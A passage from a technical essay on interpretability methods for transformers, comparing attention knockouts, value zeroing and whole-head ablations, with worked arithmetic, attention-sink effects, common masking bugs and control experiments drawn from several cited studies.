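The final colon of the worked prompt shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head there puts 0.6 of its attention on "Foo", 0.1 on "Bar" and 0.3 elsewhere. To keep the arithmetic simple, describe each value by one number, the amount by which it raises the logit of "Foo" relative to that of "Bar". Let that be +2 for "Foo" and −2 for "Bar". The blocked share is 0.7, and the blocked edges contribute $0.6 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.0$ to the output. What happens next depends on the other tokens:

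| Average value of the remaining tokens | Unmodified output | After knockout | After value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Value zeroing subtracts 1.0 in every case, while the knockout subtracts 1.0, 0.3 or 1.7, depending on the remaining tokens. When those tokens also favor "Foo", they make up for most of the loss, so the knockout subtracts only 0.3 and understates what the labels contributed. When they favor "Bar", the knockout subtracts 1.7. It changes their contribution from −0.3 to −1.0, so the head now pushes the model toward the wrong answer and can do more harm than if it were removed entirely.

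For real vectors, the knockout changes the weighted sum more than value zeroing does whenever

$$\lVert \bar v_R \rVert^2 > 2\,\bar v_R \cdot \bar v_B$$

The knockout is the larger disturbance when the remaining values are unrelated to the blocked ones, so that their dot product is near zero, and the smaller one when the remaining values closely resemble the blocked ones.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, give some evidence on how the choice affects whole models. In nine models, including Llama-3-8B, they kept only the tokens with the highest attention weights in every head, at every layer and query position, and deleted the rest. One version left the kept weights unchanged, which amounts to value zeroing on many edges. The other rescaled them to sum to 1, as a knockout would. Rescaling could substantially reduce the number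 of tokens the model needed to stay within a given loss, so value zeroing was the more damaging edit in those cases.

I wouldn't assume that ranking holds for induction heads. Deleting many weights in every head shrinks all the heads' outputs, and rescaling can restore their size. An induction knockout removes only a few edges, often with large weights, in a small fraction of the heads.

### When the freed attention goes to a sink

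The two interventions agree when $\bar v_R$ is close to zero, which happens if the remaining attention sits on a sink whose value is very small. This is likely in induction heads, because heads that find no match tend to attend to a default token, usually the first, and a knockout that hides the match creates much the same situation. The rule for choosing edges also never blocks attention to the first position, since it blocks a key position only because of the token before it, and the first position has none.

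Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, had already described this pattern in BERT, an older language model, where one head put almost all its attention on separators, periods and commas. Those tokens had small value vectors, so the head left the residual stream nearly unchanged. They interpret this as a learned workaround for heads that have nothing to add.

In recent models, the first token plays this role. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that 94 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave it more than 0.3 of their attention. They trace the sink to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is never mixed with other tokens. The first MLP layers then amplify this distinctive signal into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input.

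The special start token that Llama and Mistral models place before the text also matters, though more in Mistral-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. When Peng and colleagues left it out, Llama-3.1-8B lost sinks only in its first two layers, while the share of heads with a sink in Mistral-7B fell from 87 percent to 2 percent. A knockout in Mistral without the start token would therefore push the freed attention onto ordinary words, and could give very different results from a knockout with the token.

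All these percentages describe attention weights, so whether the sink's value is also small is worth checking separately. Bondarenko and colleagues found that heads in a vision transformer, which processes images in patches, likewise concentrated their attention on uninformative background patches, but the values of those patches were not as close to zero as in BERT.

The length of the first token's value vector can also vary between layers. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, measured it in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In layer 1, the length was 0.73, against a median of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. In layer 0, it was 10.64, about half the image median of 20.43.

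The size of the residual stream at a position does not show how long the value vector there is. From layer 1 onward in $\pi_{0.5}$, the largest entry of the residual stream at the first position was more than a thousand times the median entry, yet the value vector that the heads computed from it was short. The model normalizes its inputs before each attention layer, which removes most of the difference in size, and $W_V$ can map the remaining direction to a vector near zero.

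The most direct check is to compute, for each head and type of query position, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert \bar v_R W_O \rVert}{\lVert \bar v_B W_O \rVert}$$

on the actual prompts. A ratio of 0.05 means that the two interventions differ by only 5 percent of what value zeroing removes. The average has to cover all the remaining tokens, not just the sink. In the example with seven positions, the first token received 0.80 of the attention after the block and the other five received 0.20 between them. Even if the first token's value were exactly zero, those five could still add up to a fifth of an ordinary value vector.

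Sinks can also be in the blocked set. Crosbie and Shutova's rule blocks some edges that lead to newlines and colons, such as the one from "Bar" to the first newline in the worked prompt. Peng and colleagues note that sinks can form on punctuation as well as on the first token. If a head uses the newline as a sink, blocking it forces that attention onto other tokens and causes damage unrelated to induction. Comparing the value vectors of newlines and colons with those of words would reveal this.

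### A comparison in a robot-control model

Zheng and colleagues also applied both interventions to the same token to see how each changed the model's final output. The model, $\pi_{0.5}$, refines random noise into a plan of 50 actions in ten steps. They gave it 15 initial states from simulated kitchen tasks and edited the first token, which is a sink in this model. They either set the token's value to zero or masked its score, as in a knockout. They then compared each edited run with an unedited run that used the same observation and noise, measuring the root-mean-square difference between the two final plans.

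Value zeroing moved the plan by a median of 0.238, and score masking by 0.036. Masking had the smaller effect in all 15 states.

An obvious explanation is that the renormalized attention happened to rebuild what the first token had contributed. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the same derivation as above, holding the queries, keys and values fixed, and found the opposite. Masking changed the attention layer's own output by 5.67 on average, against 2.96 for value zeroing. This fits the formula: the blocked value was small, so most of the change came from amplifying the others. (The averages leave out query positions where some head gave the first token more than 99.99 percent of its attention. That removed less than 3 percent of positions overall but about half of them in layer 1.)

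The edit with the larger effect on the layer had the smaller effect on the final actions, and Zheng and colleagues do not know why. They found that replacing the first token's value with its value from a different observation moved the plan by a median of 0.003 or less. The value is nearly the same for every input, and the rest of the network seems to rely on it as a constant offset, so the model may need a sink even when the sink's value is small.

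Value zeroing changed the plan more than masking did, and it also led to more successes. Over 250 simulated episodes, successes rose from 107 to 140 with value zeroing and to 116 with masking, though the masking gain could be chance. A second run of the value-zeroing test gave a smaller gain, from 114 to 129.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also edited tokens that are not sinks, the first and last of the 50 action tokens, whose value vectors have about average length. Value zeroing shifted the robot's executed actions by 0.021 and masking shifted them by 0.011, and the robot succeeded 120 and 121 times, respectively. One possible explanation is that the other action tokens carried similar content, so renormalization made up for part of the loss.

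These results come from one version of one robot policy, and the main comparison concerns a sink token, not induction edges. An induction knockout instead blocks attention to content, and much of the freed attention probably goes to a sink. The results therefore can't be used to predict which intervention will do more damage to a language model's labels, but they do give a reason not to judge an intervention by how far it moves the head's output. Value zeroing on the same edges takes little extra work once the knockout is set up, so it makes sense to run both and compare the final predictions. If accuracy falls by a similar amount under both, the amplification of other edges is unlikely to explain the drop.

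### Faults in applying the mask

Most errors in applying the mask don't stop the program. They produce a plausible number for a different experiment.

The easiest mistake to make is swapping the indices, as Crosbie and Shutova do in their knockout formula. Geva and colleagues make a related mistake. Their formula blocks position $r$ from attending to position $c$, with $r \le c$, so it covers only edges to future tokens and a position's edge to itself.

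Code that followed Crosbie and Shutova's formula exactly would block only future tokens and leave the model's predictions unchanged. They report large drops in accuracy, so their experiments must have blocked more than the formula specifies. Readers can confirm which edges they blocked in their published code.

Another mistake is to multiply the scores by a mask of zeros and ones. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, correctly show that minus infinity inside the softmax has the same effect as zeroing the weights afterwards and renormalizing. The last step of their printed derivation, however, equates this with multiplying the scores by the mask. A score of 0 is not a block, because the exponential of 0 is 1. In the example with seven positions, multiplying the target's score by 0 would leave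 it with a weight of about 0.04, the same as each of the five tokens that scored 0. If its score had been negative, the "block" would even have raised its weight. (Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues say that their experiments used minus infinity.)

If every key in a row is blocked, the softmax is undefined because all the exponentials are 0 and it divides 0 by 0. The computer records the result as "not a number", which usually spreads to the whole output because even 0 times an undefined value is undefined. The condition $k < q$ prevents this. Without it, a rule that blocked the first position's only edge would leave the first row empty. Rows that contain only padding, which programs add to make prompts in a batch equally long, can cause the same failure.

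Many programs use a very large negative number in place of minus infinity, which hides the problem. If every score in a row is equally low, the softmax spreads the attention evenly over all positions, including future ones that the causal mask was supposed to exclude.

For nearly empty rows, masking the scores before the softmax is safer than deleting weights afterwards and dividing by $1-m$. When $m$ is 0.9999, the division multiplies any rounding error in the remaining weights by ten thousand. Zheng and colleagues excluded such rows from their layer measurements for this reason.

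Fast attention code can also prevent the block from taking effect. Kernels such as FlashAttention never store the full table of attention weights, so code that edits stored weights cannot work. Some support no mask other than the ordinary causal one, and a library that calls them may ignore a custom mask without warning. The researcher should switch to an implementation that computes the table explicitly, and run the unmodified model on it too, because different implementations round differently. Such differences can grow. Two runs of the same robot policy disagreed on the outcome of 7 to 11 percent of episodes, only because the hardware did not add numbers in a fixed order.

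Libraries also commonly use a single mask for all the heads in a layer, so a block written into that mask turns a test of ten heads into a test of several whole layers. The positions in the list of edges can also be wrong. A start token shifts every position by one, and padding on the left shifts them by a different amount for each prompt. If the program processes the prompt once and stores its keys and values, the block has to be active during that pass, or the lookups within the examples will happen as usual.

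A quick check on the worked prompt will catch most of these errors. In the first layer that contains a block, the blocked weights should be exactly 0 and each row should still sum to 1. The remaining weights in a row should have grown by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, and the heads outside the list should be unchanged. An empty list of edges should reproduce the unmodified predictions. If a full list reproduces them exactly, the mask is probably not reaching the model.

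## Removing the whole head for comparison

A large drop after a knockout shows that the blocked edges matter, but not whether the head's other edges matter too. To find out, the researcher also removes the whole head and compares the two drops. If blocking the induction pattern hurts as much as removing the head, the rest of the head presumably contributes little.

Removing a head means putting something in its place, because later layers still read the sum to which the head used to contribute. Every whole-head ablation therefore replaces the head's output $o_q$ with a substitute $r_q$ at each query position. The choice of substitute determines which question the experiment answers:

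| Ablation | Substitute $r_q$ | How well does the model do if the head... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the zero vector | adds nothing? |
| Mean | the head's average output on reference data | adds the same typical vector whatever the prompt? |
| Resampling | the head's output on another input, drawn at random | responds to the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | the head's output on an altered copy of the prompt | lacks only the information that the alteration removed? |
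| Optimal constant | the fixed vector that does the least damage | provides no information about the prompt, but otherwise does as little harm as possible? |

Zero ablation suits a head that attends to a sink and adds almost nothing when it finds no match, since zero is then close to one of its normal outputs. It works less well if a head adds much the same vector to every prompt and later layers depend on it, because zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but Kadem and Zheng (2026) warn in their review of such experiments, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that a mean can still produce abnormal activations on unusual inputs. They also say that the field has no principled way to tell when such abnormalities invalidate a result.

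Resampling a head's output can do more damage than replacing it with the mean from the same data. Suppose a head pushes the model toward the right answer by 1.35 on half of the reference inputs and away from it by 0.55 on the other half, while the rest of the model pushes toward it by 0.3. Mean ablation substitutes 0.4 for the head's contribution, for a total of 0.7, so the model is always right. Resampling gives a total of 1.65 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so the model is wrong half the time.

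### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm the model. Deletion is the loss of the information the head supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm the substitute itself causes, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by contradicting what the other components supply. An experimenter studying a head's importance wants the effect of deletion, but the measured drop in performance includes both.

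Their remedy is to choose the substitute that keeps the loss as low as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when the head's output is fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The average is over prompts from the task.

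The best fixed vector, $a^*$, does no more damage than zero, mean or resampling ablation. Any substitute that carries no information about the prompt is either a fixed vector or a random draw from several vectors. The expected loss of a random draw is the average of the losses that those vectors would cause if fixed, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best of them. Since all these substitutes delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

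No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the head's mean output on the task and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector to lower the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same starting point and takes up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20 prompts. It checks the loss on separate validation prompts every 50 steps and stops if the loss has not improved for 150 steps.

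The choice of substitute greatly affects the measured damage. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Their counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random ones. For the median component (attention heads and MLP blocks together), the optimal constant caused 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most components probably matter little for this task, so the ratios for the important heads could be quite different.

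The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson took counterfactual ablation as the standard because its substitutes fit the rest of the prompt well. The ranking from the optimal constant was closest to this standard, with a rank correlation of 0.91, followed by resampling and mean ablation, both at 0.83, and zero ablation at 0.59. Relying on zero ablation alone may therefore give the wrong order of importance as well as the wrong effect sizes.

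Li and Janson's proof covers only substitutes that don't depend on the prompt. After a knockout, the head's output still depends on the prompt through the unblocked edges, so the knockout can do more or less damage than the optimal constant. In an induction test, the researcher also removes many heads together, 31 in the larger Llama-3-8B test. Constants fitted one head at a time may not be the best combination, so the guarantee applies to the group only if the researcher fits them jointly.

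### What the reference data put into a mean

Crosbie and Shutova use mean ablation to remove whole heads, and set attention scores to minus infinity only to block the edges of the induction pattern. Their reference data come from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in ten genres of written and spoken English. They joined the first sentences of the pairs into 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, longer than any of their prompts, and averaged each head's output over the samples. They then cut the averages to the length of the prompt, which implies that they computed a separate average for each position.

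The substitute at the final colon is therefore an average over whatever words were at that position in unrelated text. Crosbie and Shutova describe the aim as introducing noise, but the substitute is the same for every prompt of a given length. It removes everything the head would have added in response to the prompt.

Removing the whole head removes more than the induction lookup. A head's output at the final colon may have one part that indicates which label fits this prompt and another that is the same on every prompt in the task, such as a signal that the answer should be "Foo" or "Bar". Mean ablation replaces this output with an average. An average over ordinary English sentences contains neither part. An average over other prompts from the same task keeps the common part, while the support for "Foo" and "Bar" largely cancels if the prompts are balanced. A function-vector head, which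 conveys the task, can therefore look essential under mean ablation with ordinary text but dispensable under mean ablation with task prompts.

The optimal constant has the same bias as the task mean. Because the researcher fits it on the task, it can supply anything required for every prompt, including which task it is.

One can take a narrower average by altering the prompts. Li and Janson report that, in the "Mary and John" task, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with random ones and averaged the heads' outputs over the altered prompts. The equivalent here would be to keep the words, colons and newlines but assign the labels at random, so that the average still reflects a list of labeled examples but not the rule connecting words to labels. The prompts have to line up token by token for this to work. If "grape" takes two tokens and "fig" takes one, a position-by-position average will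 mix colons with labels and newlines.

The choice between mean and zero ablation may matter less for a clean induction head. On ordinary sentences with few repeats, such a head should put much of its attention on a sink token, and what it does copy varies from sample to sample. Its average output is therefore probably small, so mean ablation with MNLI text would be close to zero ablation. A small average output is less likely for the lower-scoring heads in Crosbie and Shutova's larger group, which may have other functions on ordinary text.

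### Holding the attention patterns fixed

Whatever the substitute, removing a head also changes where later heads attend, because they form their queries and keys from a residual stream that now lacks its output. Olsson and colleagues separate this effect from the rest with a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs:

1. Run the unmodified model, save the attention weights of every head and discard the prediction.
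2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved attention weights.

If a head is removed while the attention patterns are held fixed, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the values they read no longer include the removed head's contribution. An ordinary ablation, which Olsson and colleagues call "full", changes the later heads' queries, keys and values.

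Pattern-preserving ablation misses a head's effect on where later heads attend. In the induction circuit, after an ordinary ablation of the previous-token head, the induction head no longer attends to the token it should copy. A pattern-preserving ablation keeps the induction head's saved attention to that token, so the induction head still copies it and the previous-token head looks almost useless.

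With this method, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. The finding can't show that such models don't need previous-token heads, because the later heads in the second run use attention patterns that previous-token heads helped to produce.

The advantage of this method is simpler arithmetic. Once the attention weights are fixed, each head is a linear function of its input. In a model without MLPs, removing a head then subtracts from the logits every term that involves it, apart from a rescaling by the normalization layers. This does not hold in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head could shift the inputs to an MLP enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP might also work with only one of two heads, so that removing either alone has little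 effect but removing both has a large one.

A knockout normally lets later attention change, so it should be compared with an ordinary ablation, which does the same. A pattern-preserving ablation holds later attention fixed, so comparing the knockout with it would attribute to the induction pattern disturbances in later heads that the whole-head figure excludes. A researcher who wants to freeze attention should freeze it in both experiments, changing only the rows that contain blocked edges.

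### A head with four keys

A small example shows how far the substitutes can diverge. Take one head at the final colon of a prompt whose right answer is "Foo", and describe each value, as before, by how much it raises the logit of "Foo" relative to that of "Bar". The head has four keys:

| Key | Weight | Value | Contribution | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | yes |
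| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 | no |

The normal output is 1.35. The knockout removes keys 2 and 3, and the softmax divides all the attention between the other two keys in proportion to their original weights, 0.05 and 0.10. Key 4 therefore gets two thirds of the attention, and the output is −0.67. Value zeroing leaves key 4 at its original weight, so the output is −0.10. Zero ablation gives 0. Mean ablation gives 0.4 if we suppose that is the head's average output on the reference data.

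The knockout lowers the output by 2.02. Removing the entire head lowers it by only 1.35 when the head's output is replaced with zero, or 0.95 when it is replaced with the mean. Blocking part of the head therefore does more harm than removing all of it, which also happens in some of Crosbie and Shutova's conditions. The lost lookups account for 1.45 of the 2.02. The other 0.57 comes from the extra weight on key 4, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

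This difference can change the model's answer. If the rest of the model favors "Foo" by 0.3, the total is still positive after value zeroing, zero ablation and mean ablation, so the model answers "Foo". After the knockout, the total is −0.37, so the model answers "Bar".

Now change only the weights of the unblocked keys, to 0.14 on key 1 and 0.01 on key 4. Key 1 behaves like a sink with a value of zero, and it receives most of the freed attention:

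| Intervention | Output with weights 0.05 and 0.10 | Output with weights 0.14 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Knockout | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Value zeroing | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Knockout, value zeroing and zero ablation now nearly agree, as they should for a head that does little besides the blocked lookup. Only mean ablation differs. Compared with it, the knockout still seems to do 45 percent more damage (1.51 against 1.04), but here the gap comes almost entirely from the 0.4.

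That 0.4 also pushes the model toward "Foo" by the same amount on every prompt. This helps when "Foo" is right and hurts equally when "Bar" is right, so the researcher should check the drop for each label before averaging.

### Masking every score does not remove a head

Some papers describe removing a head by setting all its attention scores to minus infinity, which extends the knockout from some edges to all of them. This can't work as described, because a softmax can't return all zeros and is undefined for a row with every edge blocked.

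Using one large negative number instead of minus infinity lets the program run, but it makes the attention uniform, so the head still returns the plain average of the values. In the four-key example, that average is 0.5, so the head still favors the right answer and the measured drop is 0.85 instead of 1.35.

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval heads, which find and copy information from a long text, and a related group that also helps carry it into another language. To remove a head, the paper's formula replaces every score in it with $-10^9$, and the paper states that the attention probabilities then "approach zero". In a 2,000-token prompt, each weight at the last position would be tiny, about 0.0005, but the 2,000 weights would still add up to 1.

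Patel and colleagues apply the same masking to random heads, which limits the harm to their conclusions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking 25 heads cut average accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 3.8 points for random heads, 17.2 for retrieval heads and 20.7 for the cross-language group. If all three groups received the same edit, the differences between them are still informative. But the formula doesn't support reading the 17.2 points as the effect of removing the retrieval heads.

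Bajaj and colleagues, whose list-repetition results helped support the prefix-matching score, describe two procedures. In what they call zero ablation, they set the head's scores to minus infinity. In what they call mean ablation, they set the scores to their mean, which they correctly say makes the attention uniform. They say they follow Crosbie and Shutova, but their mean ablation is very different. Uniform attention averages the values within the current prompt, whereas Crosbie and Shutova averaged a head's output over other texts.

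Bajaj and colleagues found that the zero version weakened the models' preference for the next word in a list more than the mean version did. They take this as a sign that eliminating the heads completely has the stronger effect. That interpretation holds only if the zero version made the heads output zero, and setting every score to minus infinity doesn't do that.

A researcher can remove the head completely by setting its attention weights to 0 after the softmax, without rescaling them, or by zeroing its output before the model adds it to the outputs of other heads. Printing the norm of that output takes one line of code and confirms that the output is zero.

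### When the two drops are comparable

A knockout is itself a replacement. In the notation used for the block, it replaces $o_q$ with $\bar v_R W_O$, the average of the remaining values after the output projection, while a whole-head ablation replaces $o_q$ with $r_q$. The two edits therefore differ by

$$\bar v_R W_O - r_q$$

The comparison is meant to detect useful information on the unblocked edges, which makes this difference large. But the difference can also be large because renormalization amplified an unhelpful value, or because $r_q$ came from unsuitable reference data. The two drops alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

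Value zeroing applied to every edge is exactly zero ablation of the whole head. When only some edges are blocked, the output of value zeroing differs from that of zero ablation by $(1-m)\,\bar v_R W_O$, which is what the unblocked edges contributed in the normal head. Knockout has no whole-head equivalent, because the softmax redistributes all the attention weight among the edges that remain. If only one edge remains, it holds all the weight, and blocking it leaves the softmax undefined.

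A researcher can still build a comparison for the knockout by setting $r_q$ to the head's average output at the final colon on other prompts from the same task, recorded with the blocks switched on. Amplification common to all the prompts then appears in both experiments. The remaining difference is what the unblocked edges add about this particular prompt, along with any amplification specific to it. This version treats a constant task signal on the unblocked edges as background, so it can't rule out that the head also conveys the task.

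In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the average comes from unrelated sentences, and the knocked-out output comes from the remaining tokens of the prompt. These two substitutes may be close for heads that fall back on a sink with a small value in both cases, but Crosbie and Shutova don't report how close. The ratio of $\lVert \bar v_R W_O - r_q \rVert$ to $\lVert o_q - r_q \rVert$, measured for each head on the actual prompts, would show this. Without it, a gap of a few points between the two drops could come from the substitutes alone.

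## Controls and measures

Suppose a knockout in 31 heads lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent. The loss of the induction lookup is one explanation, but the same drop could follow from disturbing any 31 heads, or from hiding the labels from any heads that attend to them. For each rival explanation there is an experiment in which it predicts a similar drop:

| Control | Explanation it excludes if performance holds up |
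|---|---|
| Remove random heads from the same layers | Losing any heads at that depth does this much harm |
| Block the same edges in other heads | The blocked tokens matter, whichever heads attend to them |
| Block other edges in the chosen heads, matched in number and attention share | Any disturbance of these heads' attention does this much harm |
| Repeat the intervention on an unrelated task | The heads support everything the model does |
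| Remove the heads while the model answers without examples | The heads help with the question itself, not with the examples |

The control should apply the same intervention to random heads, by removing them for whole-head ablation or blocking edges in them for the knockout. Comparing a knockout in the chosen heads with the removal of random heads changes both the heads and the intervention, so it is unclear which change caused any difference in the results.

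### Random heads

Random heads should match the chosen ones in number within each layer, because an edit in an early layer passes through more of the network than one in a late layer. The control should also use more than one random group. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) blocked all attention to the image in groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text. They measured how far the model's probability for the right answer fell on four-option questions. Blocking the most important group lowered that probability by about 0.13. The average drop for 250 random groups from the same layers was almost exactly zero, and the drops varied so little that 0.13 was 19 standard deviations from that average.

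Steering results differed greatly from knockout results. When Kadir and Sonntag pushed the heads' attention toward one part of the image instead of blocking it, random groups scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a single group could have supported almost any conclusion. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports similar instability in Ultravox, a model that takes speech, where five random groups of 29 heads, all built the same way, gave steering accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650. In Qwen2-Audio, five groups of 34 heads stayed between 0.133 and 0.158. Knocking out random heads may usually have little effect, but a researcher has to test several groups to know whether that holds for a given model and task.

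The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random groups do at least as much damage as the chosen heads, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random groups of heads, the p-value cannot fall below 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and corrected for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12. After that correction, 20 random groups could not have given a p-value below the 0.05 threshold, while 250 gave one just below it, at 0.048. *Inherited Heads* points out that error bars made by resampling the prompts don't show how much a result depends on which random heads the researcher drew.

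Random heads are also often too easy a comparison, because blocking edges does almost nothing in a head that gave them little attention. Kadir and Sonntag found that their chosen groups gave the image three to six times as much attention as any random group. They therefore also blocked attention to the image in the 100 heads that attended to it most, which did no harm. The equivalent control for an induction test is to block attention to the labels in heads that attend to them as much as the chosen heads do but have low prefix-matching scores. If this does just as much damage, the model needs attention to the labels but not induction heads in particular.

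### Other edges in the same heads

In the worked prompt, the knockout removes the attention edges from the final colon to "Foo" and "Bar". A control could instead remove the same number of edges from the colon to "shark" and "soldier", in the same heads.

Matching the attention share is harder, because it is possible only in heads and positions where the blocked share is at most one half. If the labels receive 0.7 of the colon's attention, for example, all other tokens together receive only 0.3. Part of that 0.3 may go to a sink, and blocking a sink can do harm of its own.

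Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested an alternative to knockout that keeps a head's total attention on a group of tokens fixed and changes only how the head divides it among them. The model's task was to decide which of four marked shapes in a second image matches a marked shape in the first. Zhang chose 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend from the second image to the first. On 500 items, blocking this attention lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, spreading it evenly over the first image lowered it by 17.2, and shuffling it lowered it by 18.2. The same edits lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points in ten random groups of heads and three groups matched for attention.

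The extra versions were necessary. After plain blocking, about half the items had residual-stream vectors whose length fell outside the range that covers 98 percent of unmodified runs. Blocking lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points among the other items, so the blocking result alone could have come mostly from pushing the model into states it never normally enters. Spreading and shuffling kept at least 94 percent of the items in the normal range and lowered accuracy just as much on those items.

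Shuffling would suit the labels in an induction test. In the earlier example, attention of 0.6 on "Foo" (value +2) and 0.1 on "Bar" (value −2) contributed 1.0 in total. Splitting the same 0.7 equally between the labels changes their contribution to 0, and swapping the two weights changes it to −1.0. Nothing else in the head is amplified, so any damage comes from losing the preference for the right label. The edit preserves whatever the head conveys just by attending to labels, such as that the answer should be one of them.

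Another approach is to block many kinds of edges in the same layers and compare the effects. *Deneb-Vritra* examines Laya, a model that scores multiple-choice options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token at which the model computes the score. Khan, Akhil P and Shaik moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, and a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9 percent of 320 cases. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this rate to 16.2 percent. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four neighboring layers.

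Those control edges outnumbered the ones that mattered and often carried more attention. The text makes up 38.5 percent of the tokens that a marker can attend to, and the option's own name and description make up 2.5 percent. The question receives about 27 percent of the markers' attention in the middle layers, while the names receive about 12 percent even in the layers where they get the most. So neither the number of blocked edges nor the attention on them explains the result. Blocking attention to the descriptions had the opposite effect, raising the figure from 66.9 to 86.2 percent, because the descriptions were the evidence against the misplaced names.

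Blocking attention can correct some answers and spoil others, and overall accuracy shows only the net change. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL about one image while showing it five irrelevant ones, and counted the corrected and spoiled answers separately. In layers 9 to 17, blocking the text's attention to the irrelevant images corrected 47 percent of the errors those images had caused and spoiled 5 percent of the answers that had been right all along. Blocking the images' attention to everything before them, including other images, corrected 10 percent and spoiled 57 percent. Separate counts are also useful in an induction test, because a 5-point fall in accuracy could mean that the model lost 5 correct answers in every hundred, or that it lost 25 and gained 20, which looks more like general disruption.

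### The cultural-binding test

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, by Floro and Benedetto, is a good example of edge controls in practice. One of its prompts asks which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on Feng Shui: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American, or (c) either. Floro and Benedetto wanted to know which heads connect a cultural item with its related identity. (Whether a model ought to use that connection in such a choice is a separate question, and their results don't depend on the answer.)

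They built 847 pairs of prompts. In the matching version, one of the two people has the identity related to the item. In the mismatching version, an unrelated identity takes its place. The score for each prompt, and the difference between the versions, are

$$S = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

A lower $S$ means the model is more likely to pick one of the people. Binding strength is the size of the average $\Delta S$.

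Floro and Benedetto selected two or three heads per model whose attention from the identities to the item best distinguished the two versions. In those heads, they blocked attention from the related identity to the item. As a control, they blocked attention from the unrelated identity to the same item. The changes in binding strength, in percent, were:

| Model | Related, instruction-tuned | Related, base | Unrelated, instruction-tuned | Unrelated, base |
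|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5 | −9.0 | +5.8 | +6.7 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2 | −13.8 | +5.6 | +5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4 | −14.5 | +5.9 | +11.8 (not significant) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3 | −17.4 | +5.3 | −0.5 (not significant) |

The control is a close match. It uses the same heads, item and kind of query token, and each identity plays each role equally often, which evens out differences in token count. The main mismatch is in attention. The selection favored heads that treat related identities differently, so the related identity probably attends more to the item, and blocking its edges would then have a larger effect regardless of what information they carry. That could explain why the control's effect is smaller, but not why it is in the opposite direction. Still, the control's shift of 5 or 6 percent is not negligible compared with a main effect of 12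 percent in Nemo.

For the random-head control, Floro and Benedetto blocked the related identity's edges in the same number of other heads from the same layers. They did this 100 times in each of the four instruction-tuned models. The average change was within 0.2 percent of zero and the standard deviation was at most 1.0, so none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads. They skipped this control in the base models, where binding is much weaker (0.04 to 0.19, against 0.91 to 3.45 after instruction tuning).

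Floro and Benedetto acknowledge a remaining weakness in selecting the heads by how well their attention distinguishes matching from mismatching prompts, then testing them on that same distinction. Testing the same heads in the base models, after selecting them in the instruction-tuned ones, reduces this problem a little, but testing them on new cultural items would reduce it more.

### Scaling an edge up or down

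A knockout is all or nothing. Floro and Benedetto also varied the strength of the edges gradually. They computed each head's output with the block ($o_{\text{KO}}$) and without it ($o$), and combined the two:

$$o(\alpha) = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{KO}})$$

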